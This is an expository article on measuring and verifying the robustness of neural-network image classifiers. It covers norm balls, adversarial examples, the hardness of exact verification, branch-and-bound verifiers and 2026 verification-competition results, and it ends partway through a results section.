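# Testing image classifiers against realistic perturbations when exact robustness over a norm ball cannot be computed

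## What robustness to input changes means and how it is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as a type of traffic sign or a diagnosis for a tissue sample. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn the assignment from labelled examples. A classifier's robustness is the degree to which its answers stay correct when the picture changes in ways that should not matter. Such a change, called a *perturbation*, can occur when the sun goes behind a cloud, dirt settles on the lens, a sign stands a little further to the left, or a sensor element fails. An attacker can also craft a perturbation pixel by pixel to force an error. Zhao (2025) notes in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* that most research concerns this worst case. The usual mathematical definition of robustness also comes from it, but robustness in this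 sense usually cannot be computed exactly for networks of practical size. Engineers therefore often test a classifier against the changes it will meet in use, and they can sometimes prove something about its behaviour under those changes.

### Images as points, and the margin

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 grey pixels, which become 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). A colour pixel takes three numbers, so a 32 × 32 photograph from CIFAR-10, another standard collection, becomes 3,072 numbers. Each image is therefore a point in a space of 784 or 3,072 dimensions, and a perturbation moves that point.

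Much of the work on proving robustness deals with ReLU (rectified linear unit) networks. Each layer takes a vector x, computes weighted sums of its entries, adds a constant to each sum and replaces negative results with zero. Its output is max(0, Wx + b), where the weights W and constants b come from training. The next layer does the same to that output. The last layer normally skips the zeroing and gives one score per class, and the network's answer is the class with the highest score.

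The *margin* is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. If k is the correct class and zⱼ(x) is the score of class j,

M(x) = zₖ(x) − max zⱼ(x), taking the maximum over all j ≠ k.

The classifier is right when the margin M(x) is positive. If a picture of a stop sign scores 4.1 for "stop", 3.6 for "yield" and 0.2 for "speed limit", the margin is 4.1 − 3.6 = 0.5. Some papers reverse the sign. For example, *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) uses a function that is zero or positive when the network errs.

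As an example small enough to work out by hand, suppose a network takes images with two pixels, x₁ on the left and x₂ on the right, and identifies the brighter one. The hidden layer computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), and the output layer returns these unchanged as the scores for "left" and "right". The image (0.6, 0.4) gets scores of 0.2 and 0, so its margin is 0.2. Whenever "left" is the correct answer, the margin is x₁ − x₂.

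### Distances and the norm ball

Most measurements of robustness use one of three distances between images. The ℓ∞ distance ("ell infinity") is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ0 distance is the number of pixels that changed, regardless of how much. The same edit can be small in one distance and large in another.

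| Change to a 784-pixel image | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel changes by 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 784 |
| One black pixel turns white | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four pixels change by 0.5 each | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| A white stroke, 20 pixels tall and one wide, moves one pixel sideways | 1 | 6.3 | 40 |

Moving a stroke by one pixel would not change how anyone reads a digit, yet it is by far the largest of the four changes when measured by ℓ2 distance.

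A *norm ball* of radius ε around an image x is the set of all images within distance ε of x. In the two-pixel case, the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.15 around (0.6, 0.4) is the square where x₁ runs from 0.45 to 0.75 and x₂ from 0.25 to 0.55. The ℓ2 ball of the same radius is the disc inscribed in this square. The ℓ0 ball of radius 1 is a cross containing every image that keeps at least one of the two original pixel values.

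The usual ℓ∞ radii are 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, which Robey (2024) uses in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. A radius of 8/255 means eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. For ℓ0, *FocusBranch* (2026) uses balls of three to six changed pixels, and three pixels in a colour image contain nine numbers. Calling a network robust is meaningless without specifying the distance and the radius, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) counts both as part of the specification.

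### How the ball became the standard test set

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term *adversarial example* in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the nearest image, in ℓ2 distance, that it misclassified. Finding the exact nearest image was too hard, so they used a numerical optimiser to find a close one. The resulting changes could be too small for a person to see. Accuracy was 0% on images with these crafted changes, compared with 51% on images with strong random noise.

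Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an explanation for adversarial examples and gave a reason to measure input changes in the ℓ∞ norm. An 8-bit image file discards brightness differences below 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not treat two images differently when no pixel differs by more than the file can record. The images whose pixels each differ from the original by at most ε form an ℓ∞ ball. They changed the classification given by GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, with ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step in the file.

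One explanation for adversarial examples is that many small changes to the input add up. An attacker who moves each of n input values by ε, always in the direction that raises a weighted sum of them, raises that sum by εmn, where m is the average size of the weights. The effect grows with n, while the ℓ∞ distance stays at ε. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so with ε = 0.007 and weights all of size 0.01, the sum moves by about 10.5. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel and the typical shift is about εm√n, or 0.03, which is why random noise is a poor way to find adversarial examples.

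The ball became popular partly because it is easy to specify, so two laboratories using the same images, distance and ε test the same set. But it began as a stand-in for perceptibility. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, describes the norm as a proxy for whether a person would notice the change, and calls perceptibility subjective. The proxy is reasonable for very small ℓ∞ changes, which almost never alter what a picture shows. However, a change that leaves the content intact can still be large in norm, as in the example of the moved stroke.

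### Three questions that share a name

People use "exact robustness" for the answers to at least three different questions about a ball.

One question is whether a ball of fixed radius ε contains a *counterexample*, meaning an image that the network misclassifies. It contains none exactly when the lowest margin in the ball is positive. In the two-pixel network, an ℓ∞ change of ε can darken the left pixel and brighten the right one, which lowers the margin by 2ε. At ε = 0.15 the lowest margin is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, at the corner (0.45, 0.55), so the ball contains a counterexample.

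Another measure is the *robust radius*, the distance from an image to the nearest one that the network classifies differently. For the image (0.6, 0.4), it is 0.1 in ℓ∞, about 0.14 in ℓ2 and one pixel in ℓ0. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, call this pointwise robustness and use it to define two measures for a whole dataset. Adversarial frequency is the share of images whose radius is at most ε. Adversarial severity is the average radius among those images, and a smaller value is worse.

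The remaining question is what fraction of the ball the network misclassifies. In the example, the errors fill a small triangle in one corner of the square, with area 0.005 out of 0.09, or 5.6%. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) call this fraction the adversarial density in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*. Unlike the answers to the other two questions, it depends on how likely each point in the ball is assumed to be. The 5.6% assumes that all points are equally likely.

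These measures can rank two networks in opposite orders. Baluta and colleagues illustrate this with a pair of classifiers in which the first has both the larger robust radius and the larger misclassified share, because its errors start further out but take up most of the ball. The radius matters more against an attacker who can pick any point. For settings without an attacker, Webb and colleagues argue that most applications can accept some risk, so the probability of failure is the useful number. That seems right, but treating all points in an ℓ∞ ball as equally likely models independent noise on every pixel, which does not look like a cloud or a smear on the lens.

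All of these questions are hard in the formal sense; the yes-or-no version is already NP-complete for ReLU networks. In practice the radius comes from asking the yes-or-no question again and again. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, set out the procedure:

1. Start with a small radius known to be safe and a large one known to fail.
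2. Test a radius in between.
3. If the ball is free of counterexamples, its radius becomes the new lower limit. If a counterexample turns up, the upper limit drops to that counterexample's own distance, which may be less than the radius tested.
4. Stop when the two limits are close enough, or when time runs out.

For the two-pixel image, the search starts with bounds of 0 and 0.3. The test fails at 0.15, succeeds at 0.075, and then fails at 0.1125, so the radius is between 0.075 and 0.1125.

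Time often runs out on real networks. Elsaleh and colleagues tried to find the radius to within 0.001 for 1,000 MNIST digits on a fully connected network. Within the time limit, the standard procedure finished for 160 digits, and a version that reuses information from larger radii finished for 185.

### Finding a counterexample, failing to find one, and proving there is none

A counterexample settles the yes-or-no question, because anyone can run the network on it and see the error. An *attack* searches for a counterexample, usually by following the direction in which the margin falls fastest. An attack that finds none does not prove that none exists, because it checks only a tiny fraction of the images in the allowed ball. The usual CIFAR-10 ball allows up to 17 settings for each of 3,072 values, or up to roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰ images, even counting only those that a file can store.

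Bastani and colleagues showed that a search can miss existing adversarial examples. They retrained a network on the adversarial examples that one attack had found. The network then appeared more robust when measured with that attack, but not when measured with a second, more accurate method. It had learned to resist the first attack, but adversarial examples remained. Random sampling has a related limit. Webb and colleagues note that when their method finds no violations, this gives only a statistical estimate that none exist.

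Ruling out counterexamples requires a *verifier*, a program that analyzes all the images in the ball together. It tries to prove that the lowest margin over the ball is above zero. A positive lower bound on that margin is enough, so the verifier does not have to find its exact value. If the lowest margin is 0.05, for example, a calculation guaranteeing that it is at least 0.01 proves robustness. A cruder calculation guaranteeing only that it is at least −0.1 is also correct, but does not settle whether the classifier is robust.

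A verifier is *sound* if it never proves a false property, and *complete* if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Safety depends on soundness, since a false proof is worse than no answer. Even a complete verifier may need more time than anyone will wait, so a run can end with a proof, a counterexample, or no decision. Papers often label a proof UNSAT and a counterexample SAT, which confuses newcomers. The verifier searches for an image that satisfies the description of an error, so SAT means it found one.

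A counterexample found by an attack gives an upper bound on an image's robust radius, and a verifier's proof gives a lower bound. The radius lies between these bounds, but its exact value is unknown unless they meet.

Verifiers also need to be tested for soundness. *SoundnessBench* (2024) provides networks trained so that ordinary attacks miss their planted counterexamples. A verifier that reports "proved" on one of these problems has a bug. The problems are difficult even for specialised tools. For one problem of this kind that has a counterexample, the tables in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) list a running time for only one tool, 113 seconds.

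### Perturbation families

A norm ball lets each pixel change independently, whereas physical changes usually affect pixels together. For example, all the pixels darken when the light dims. A *perturbation family* describes such changes with a function T(x, θ) that turns an image x into a changed image, where θ stands for a few parameters such as brightness, angle or shift. The images to test are then all T(x, θ) with θ in an allowed range.

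With one parameter, that set is a curve through the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images, and with two it is a surface. Neither has any volume in that space, so a random draw from the ball will practically never fall in the set.

A robustness result for a norm ball does not generally carry over to a family of transformed images, or vice versa, as the two-pixel network shows. Suppose the transformation adds the same amount θ to both pixels, so that T(x, θ) = (x₁ + θ, x₂ + θ), with θ between −0.15 and 0.15. The family is a diagonal line across the square, and the margin is 0.2 at every point on it. The network is therefore right on the whole family, although the ball around the same image contains a counterexample. If θ can go up to 0.3, the family also includes the image (0.9, 0.7), which lies well outside the ball, so a proof about the ball would not cover it.

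A classifier can also fail often on a family of changes when no attacker is choosing among them. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, tested ResNet-18, a widely used image network, on slides of colorectal tissue. It classified 90.68% of the unaltered images correctly. The average share of correct answers was 62.84% under random brightness changes in one direction, 76.83% in the other, and 40.20% under motion blur. A larger network, ResNet-50, did better on the unaltered images but not consistently better on the altered ones.

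For a family of perturbations with parameters θ, one can still ask whether any allowed θ causes an error, how far θ can go before an error appears, and what share of the allowed settings cause errors. The search now covers a few parameters instead of the thousands of pixel values that define a point in the norm ball.

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) reports that, despite considerable progress, verifying robustness over the whole norm ball often remains infeasible for hard cases with a reasonable amount of computation. An engineer whose network is one of those cases still has to decide whether to deploy it. To do so, the engineer needs to choose a smaller set of changes to test instead and judge how much evidence of robustness a pass on that set provides.

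## Why exact robustness over a whole ball is hard to compute

The direct way to find the lowest margin in a ball would be to run the network on every image the ball contains. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, an ℓ∞ ball is a box with 150,528 dimensions, one for each input value. At each corner, every value is at its lowest or highest allowed level, so the box has 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ corners, about 10⁴⁵³¹³. A computer testing 10¹⁸ images a second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10³⁶ of them.

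Even checking every corner of the box would not be enough, because the lowest margin can lie inside it. For example, a network with a single input x can have the margin ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x) − 0.1, where ReLU(a) = max(0, a). This margin equals |x − 0.5| − 0.1. On the interval from −1 to 1, it is 1.4 at the left end, 0.4 at the centre and 0.4 at the right end, but −0.1 at x = 0.5. An exact method must therefore account for a continuum of inputs. This is possible for ReLU networks because they consist of finitely many linear pieces.

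### Splitting a network into linear cases

A ReLU unit is *on* when it passes a positive number through unchanged, and *off* when it returns zero. Once every unit's state is fixed, the network is a linear function plus a constant. The inputs that produce a given pattern of states satisfy a list of linear inequalities, one per unit. Minimising a linear function under linear inequalities is a linear programme, which computers can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

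Here is a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), margin = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂.

Let the ball have centre (0, 0) and ℓ∞ radius ε = 1. It is then a square in which both inputs run from −1 to 1, and its diagonals cut it into four triangles, one for each pattern.

| h₁ | h₂ | Margin in this triangle | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2.5 − 2x₁ | 0.5 |
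| on | off | 2.5 − x₁ − x₂ | 0.5 |
| off | on | 2.5 − x₁ + x₂ | 0.5 |
| off | off | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The lowest margin in the ball is 0.5, so the ball contains no counterexample. The same calculation for radius ε gives a lowest margin of 2.5 − 2ε, which reaches zero at the robust radius, ε = 1.25.

If n units are each on for some inputs in the ball and off for others, there are up to 2ⁿ patterns of on and off units. Both units are off throughout the ball of radius 1 around (−3, 0), for example, so n is 0 and there is only one case to check. Many patterns also match no input. Ten straight lines cut a plane into at most 56 pieces, so in a network with two inputs and one layer of ten hidden units, at most 56 of the 1,024 patterns can occur.

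In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) describe an exact algorithm that uses this. Layer by layer, it cuts each region where the next layer's units switch state, discards the empty pieces and solves a linear programme on each piece that remains. For a network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n units per hidden layer, the running time grows roughly as n to the power (ℓ − 1)d. With two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 units (ℓ = 2), that is 100², or 10,000. With the 784 inputs of an MNIST digit, it is 10¹⁵⁶⁸, so it would be faster to go through all 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) patterns.

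### Bounds that settle many cases at once

Verifiers try to avoid most of these cases by bound propagation, which computes ranges guaranteed to contain every value the network can take on the ball. The simplest version uses intervals. In the example, x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2, and so does h₂. The margin is therefore at least 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5, which is inconclusive. The bound is this low because it allows both units to reach 2 at once, which would require x₁ = 2, outside the ball.

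The triangle relaxation keeps some of the link between a unit and its inputs. Suppose the sum a that enters a unit lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The unit's output h is then at least 0, at least a, and at most u(a − l)/(u − l), which is the straight line joining the two ends of the ReLU curve. These three inequalities enclose a triangle, and a linear programme can handle them. With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper line is a/2 + 1. Adding up both units gives

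h₁ + h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3,

so the margin is at least −0.5. This is tighter than −1.5 and still inconclusive.

Branch and bound combines relaxation with case splitting. The verifier first bounds the network's output over the whole ball. If the result is inconclusive, it picks an undecided unit, splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case, and bounds each one. In the example, it splits on h₁ first.

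1. If h₁ is off, it contributes nothing. Since h₂ is at most 2, the margin is at least 0.5, which settles this case without a decision about h₂.
2. If h₁ is on, it equals x₁ + x₂ exactly, but the triangle for h₂ still allows the two outputs to add up to 3 at the corner (1, 1). The bound stays at −0.5, so the verifier splits on h₂ as well.
   - With h₂ on, the outputs add up to 2x₁, which is at most 2, and the margin is at least 0.5.
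   - With h₂ off, they add up to x₁ + x₂, which is also at most 2, and the margin is again at least 0.5.

Checking three cases proves the property, while full enumeration required four. The reduction can be much greater in a larger network. If a bound settles a case while 50 units are still undecided, up to 2⁵⁰ patterns no longer need to be checked.

| Method | Lower bound on the margin at ε = 1 | Radii it can prove safe |
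|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1.5 | below 0.625 |
| Triangle relaxation | −0.5 | below 0.833 |
| Branch and bound | 0.5 | below 1.25 |

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports that the best tools of 2026 all compute linear bounds on graphics processors inside a branch-and-bound loop. The winner, α,β-CROWN, also adjusts the slopes of its linear bounds to tighten them and incorporates the result of each split into the bounds. In the worst case, the bounds still stay inconclusive until every unit has a fixed state, and the search goes through all 2ⁿ patterns.

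### A logic problem inside a ball

There is strong evidence that no method can be fast on every network, even with better bounds. This evidence comes from 3-SAT, a problem in logic. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", each built from three different variables that can be true or false. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause true. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

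Any such formula can be turned into a small ReLU network and a ball. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each of the n variables, where 1 means true and 0 means false. The set of possible inputs, [0, 1]ⁿ, is the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1/2 around (1/2, …, 1/2), and its 2ⁿ corners are the possible assignments.

Each clause becomes one ReLU term that is positive when the clause fails. For the clause above the term is

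ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃).

The term is 1 at the corner (0, 1, 0), where all three parts of the clause are false, and 0 at the other seven corners.

Inputs such as 0.5 are neither true nor false, and at the centre of the box every clause term is zero whatever the formula says. So each variable also gets a penalty,

x − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5),

which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. It equals the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1.

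Let F(x) be the sum of all clause terms and all penalties. No term or penalty is negative on the box, so F is zero only at a corner where every clause is true. F therefore reaches zero exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

If the formula is unsatisfiable, F is at least 1 everywhere in the box. To show this, we round each coordinate of an arbitrary point in the box to the nearer of 0 and 1. The penalty on each variable equals the distance its coordinate moves. Since no assignment satisfies the formula, some clause has all three parts false at the rounded point. If the values of those parts added up to s before rounding, then the penalties on the clause's three variables add up to s and the clause term is at least 1 − s, so F is at least 1 at the original point.

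Let F(x) be the score of the correct class, and let the only other class have a constant score of 1/2. The margin is then F(x) − 1/2. At the centre it is (n − 1)/2, so the network classifies the centre correctly. Over the whole ball, the lowest margin is −1/2 if the formula is satisfiable and at least 1/2 if it is not. A verifier that could decide robustness over every such ball in polynomial time could therefore also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

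The construction also shows how a relaxation can give a useless bound. In the penalty, the triangle relaxation lets ReLU(x − 0.5) take any value up to x/2, so the penalty can fall to zero for every x. The clause terms are also zero at the centre of the box. The relaxed lower bound on F is therefore 0 for every formula, and a verifier cannot use it to distinguish satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones until it starts to split.

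### What exactly is NP-complete

A yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate, which is evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. For 3-SAT, the certificate is a satisfying assignment. A question is NP-complete if it is in NP and at least as hard as every other question in NP. The class co-NP contains the questions for which every "no" answer has a short certificate.

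For ReLU networks with rational weights and ℓ∞ balls:

- "Does this ball contain a counterexample?" is NP-complete.
- "Is this ball free of counterexamples?" is co-NP-complete.

The 3-SAT network shows that the first question is at least as hard as anything in NP. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) shows that the question is also in NP, using a certificate that lists the state of every unit and names the output condition that fails. With those states fixed, the network is linear, so a checker only has to solve a linear programme to find out whether an input produces those states and that failure. A counterexample alone is not obviously a short enough certificate, since nothing obvious rules out that every counterexample needs an enormous number of digits.

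Wurm's argument covers ℓ∞ and ℓ1 balls (ℓ1 distance is the sum of the sizes of all changes) because both have flat sides that linear inequalities can describe. It does not carry over to the curved ℓ2 ball, but the ℓ2 problem is no easier than the ℓ1 problem. Wurm adds ReLU layers in front of a network, and these layers squeeze the ℓ2 ball onto the ℓ1 ball inside it while leaving the points of the ℓ1 ball where they are. A fast method for the ℓ2 problem would therefore also solve the ℓ1 problem.

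A reported counterexample is quick to check, and the competition's organisers checked every one that the tools submitted in 2026. A report that a ball is safe can be harder to check. Unless NP and co-NP are the same class, which few expect, some safe balls have no short proof of safety in any proof system. The competition accepts "safe" answers without proof unless another tool produces a counterexample. Its organisers name machine-checkable proofs as a longer-term goal.

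### How small a network can be and still be hard

These hardness results would matter little if they held only for unusual or very large networks. Katz and colleagues (2017) gave the first proof in the paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex. Their network had one hidden layer and took its inputs from a box, but it needed more outputs than inputs. Weng and colleagues (2018) needed only one output but set no limit on the number of layers. Sälzer and Lange (2021) repaired flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem stays NP-complete even with one hidden layer, very simple conditions on inputs and outputs, and weights drawn from a few values.

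The 3-SAT construction above has one hidden layer and, if the margin counts as the output, a single output. Its ball spans the whole range from black to white, much more than the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255. Rescaling the first layer's weights would make the construction work on a smaller ball, but Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) prove a more general result in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*. They show that verifying a network with one hidden layer and one output is co-NP-hard on any input set with some interior, whatever its size or shape.

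Their proof uses networks without additive constants, so multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. If the output is positive anywhere, it is therefore also positive at points arbitrarily close to the origin, and shrinking the ball does not make it easier to decide whether it contains a point with positive output. This decision encodes a graph problem that is also NP-complete. Given a graph whose links have positive or negative weights, the problem is to decide whether the nodes can be divided into two groups so that the links between the groups have a positive total weight. For each link between nodes i and j, the network adds the link's weight times ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ), which equals |xᵢ − xⱼ|. Setting xᵢ to 1 in one group and 0 in the other makes the output equal to the total weight of the links between the groups.

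*Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) shows that finding a counterexample is also NP-complete for narrow networks, with four inputs and at most four units in each hidden layer, provided the number of layers can grow. The networks in its proof simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Of the four numbers the network carries, two hold the tape and the machine's current state, written as base-4 digits, and the third is scratch space. The fourth rises above zero as soon as the simulation reads an invalid digit. It is needed because most points in the input box do not encode a tape, and it does the same job as the penalty on 0.5 in the 3-SAT network. Each step of the computation takes one block of layers, so a longer computation needs a deeper network but no extra width.

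The problem remains hard when a smooth activation function replaces ReLU. Bournez and colleagues prove that a version allowing a small tolerance in the output is NP-complete for networks of width six with tanh, sigmoid, GELU and other common activations.

Exact robustness can be hard to compute even with one input variable if the network is deep, according to the 2025 paper by Froese and colleagues. The search is then along a line segment, but the network's output can have many straight pieces on that segment. A layer with two units can compute 2x − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5), which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Each repetition of this layer doubles the number of straight pieces, so there are 1,048,576 after 20 repetitions.

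For networks with a fixed number of layers, the region-by-region algorithm runs in polynomial time for any fixed number of inputs, but the exponent grows with the number of inputs. The same paper shows that this growth is essentially unavoidable under the exponential time hypothesis, the assumption that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. This growth is a large part of the reason to verify perturbation families, which have only a few parameters.

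### Approximate answers and exact counts

Even approximating the robust radius is hard. Weng and colleagues showed in 2018 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the radius in ℓ1 distance to within a factor of 0.99 ln n for every ReLU network with n units. For 10,000 units that factor is about 9, a much weaker guarantee than the factor of two that would often be enough for an engineer.

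The lowest margin is no easier to approximate. In the 3-SAT network it is either −1/2 or at least 1/2, so any estimate with a guaranteed error below 1/2 would be enough to determine whether the formula is satisfiable. Froese and colleagues proved in 2025 that approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, a sound verifier that always finishes in polynomial time will fail to prove some safe balls safe. If it could prove them all safe, one could solve 3-SAT in polynomial time by treating every ball it failed to prove safe as unsafe.

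One way to avoid checking the whole ball is to use the margin's Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which the margin can change per unit of distance. Dividing the margin at the centre by this constant gives a radius within which the margin must stay positive. In the two-unit example, the margin at the centre is 2.5 and changes by at most 2 per unit of ℓ∞ distance, so the radius is 1.25, which is also the exact robust radius. In general, the result is only a lower bound on the exact radius. Computing the constant exactly is NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer, and approximating it within any constant factor is NP-hard for networks with two. An upper bound on the constant is easier to compute and still gives a valid radius, but a smaller one.

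The share of the ball that the network misclassifies is harder still to compute exactly. Marzari and colleagues (2023) proved that counting the inputs that violate a property is #P-complete. #P contains counting problems, such as finding how many assignments satisfy a formula, and anyone who knows that number also knows whether any assignment satisfies it.

With a small change to the 3-SAT network, the misclassified share of the box determines the number of satisfying assignments. The change doubles the weight of the three parts in every clause term, so that the example clause becomes ReLU(1 − 2x₁ − 2(1 − x₂) − 2x₃), and lowers the other class's score to 1/4. The network then misclassifies a point only if its coordinates lie within a total distance of 1/4 of a satisfying corner. Near such a corner every clause term is zero, because at least one part of each clause is above 3/4, whereas near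 any other corner some clause term is above 1/2. Each satisfying assignment therefore contributes one misclassified piece of the box, with volume (1/4)ⁿ/n!, and the pieces do not overlap. Dividing the misclassified share by this volume gives the number of satisfying assignments. For example, a formula with one clause on three variables has seven satisfying assignments, so the network misclassifies 7/384 of the box, about 1.8%.

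Rough estimates are still possible. If one can draw random points from the ball, 10,000 of them give the misclassified share to within about one percentage point with 95% confidence, whatever the dimension. But sampling cannot distinguish a share of zero from a share of 10⁻³⁰. For the 3-SAT network with 20 variables, for example, a single satisfying assignment accounts for about 4 × 10⁻³¹ of the ball.

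### Whether the worst case matters for ordinary networks

All these proofs use networks with hand-picked weights. They show that some networks are hard to verify, but not how common such networks are among those trained on photographs. 3-SAT is also hard in the worst case, yet programs have long handled many large industrial formulas.

The 2026 verification competition included networks of the hand-picked kind in its SAT ReLU benchmark. Its 100 networks were built from random 3-SAT formulas, 50 satisfiable and 50 not, by a construction much like the one above. Each network has a single hidden layer, with one unit per clause and two per variable. The correct answers are known in advance, so the benchmark is mainly useful for catching bugs in verifiers. With about 100 seconds per network, four tools (α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright) solved all 100.

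These networks were small, with 2 to 100 variables and at most 700 hidden units. Even so, a box with 100 dimensions has about 10³⁰ corners, so the four tools did far better than brute force. An engineer can infer little about one small network from the fact that the general problem is in a hard class. The weaker tools, though, were much better at finding counterexamples than at proving that none existed. NNV and n2v each found all 50 counterexamples but proved none of the 50 safe cases, and ACT found all 50 and proved one.

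An ordinary network tends to be hard to verify when many of its units stay undecided after the first round of bounds. Relusplitter, another benchmark in the competition, isolates this effect by rewriting the network in an existing verification problem so that it computes the same function with more undecided units. For example, a unit whose output a always lies between 1 and 3 is always on and needs no split, but it can be replaced with 2 + ReLU(a − 2) − ReLU(2 − a), which gives the same output with two undecided units. The benchmark has 120 problems, some original and some rewritten. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all of them, NeuralSAT solved 108 and PyRAT solved 94.

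Two networks that agree on every image can differ in how hard they are to verify, and their accuracy can't be used to tell which is harder. The number of undecided units usually grows with the radius of the ball and the size of the network, and both tend to be large in the cases engineers care about. Assuming P ≠ NP, the theorems rule out a method that is fast on every network. Whether a particular image classifier is hard to verify has to be tested by running a verifier on it with a time limit.

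## How far verifiers and cheaper methods get on full balls

The annual Verification of Neural Networks Competition runs this kind of test on hundreds of networks. Each problem consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs, a condition on the output and a time limit. In 2026 the organisers ran 13 tools on cloud machines of equal cost. A tool gained 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, lost 150 for a wrong answer and got nothing for running out of time. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%.

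That figure overstates what a verifier can do for an image classifier, where results are much more mixed. Nearly a third of the problems come from one benchmark of small sentence classifiers with 30 inputs, and others concern aircraft controllers or power grids.

### What has become feasible

The clearest progress is on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks, each with 300 hidden units, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When Katz and colleagues introduced verification queries for them in 2017, some took days and some never finished. In 2026 α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 queries within a limit of 116 seconds per query, often in a few seconds. However, each network has only five inputs, far fewer than an image classifier.

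A network's size alone no longer prevents verification. VGG16 sorts photographs of 224 × 224 pixels into 1,000 classes and has 138 million parameters (learned weights and constants), yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 queries about it safe. Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each.

How much these proofs cover depends on how many input values may change and by how much. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports queries that allow changes to anywhere from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, which describes the same benchmark in its first year, reports a maximum of just over 95,000 values. The proposer left out full ℓ∞ balls that year because the program that read the problem files could not handle them. The 2026 benchmark still carries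 the 2022 name and links to the 2022 files, so it is unclear whether any of the 18 queries covers a full ball.

Neither description gives ε, which matters even more. If ε is small enough, almost no unit can change state and nearly any query becomes easy. α,β-CROWN took between 9 and 27 seconds on 15 of the 18 queries and more than 17 minutes on each of the other three, which suggests that most of them were easy. The result shows that a verifier can process a network of this size, but not that VGG16 is robust to visible changes.

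Verifiers also take less work to build than they used to. Two developers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. It came second overall, close behind α,β-CROWN, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

### Image classifiers that remain out of reach

The table shows the 2026 results on five image classifier benchmarks. The first three had a limit of 100 seconds per problem, and the last two averaged 360 and 480 seconds.

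| Benchmark | Problems | Tool | Proved safe | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, two residual networks | 200 | α,β-CROWN | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet, one residual network | 200 | Vibecheck | 139 | 39 | 22 |
| CIFAR-10, two vision transformers | 200 | α,β-CROWN | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Certified training, six convolutional networks | 60 | α,β-CROWN | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic signs, three binarised networks | 45 | α,β-CROWN | 0 | 36 | 9 |

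CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are collections of small photographs with 100 and 200 classes. The best tools settled 80% of the CIFAR-100 problems and 89% of the TinyImageNet problems. They would settle a larger share of an unfiltered test set, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed both benchmarks, first removed every image that CROWN, a basic form of bound propagation, could already prove safe. The team kept some images with known counterexamples, about 18% on CIFAR-100, to catch unsound tools.

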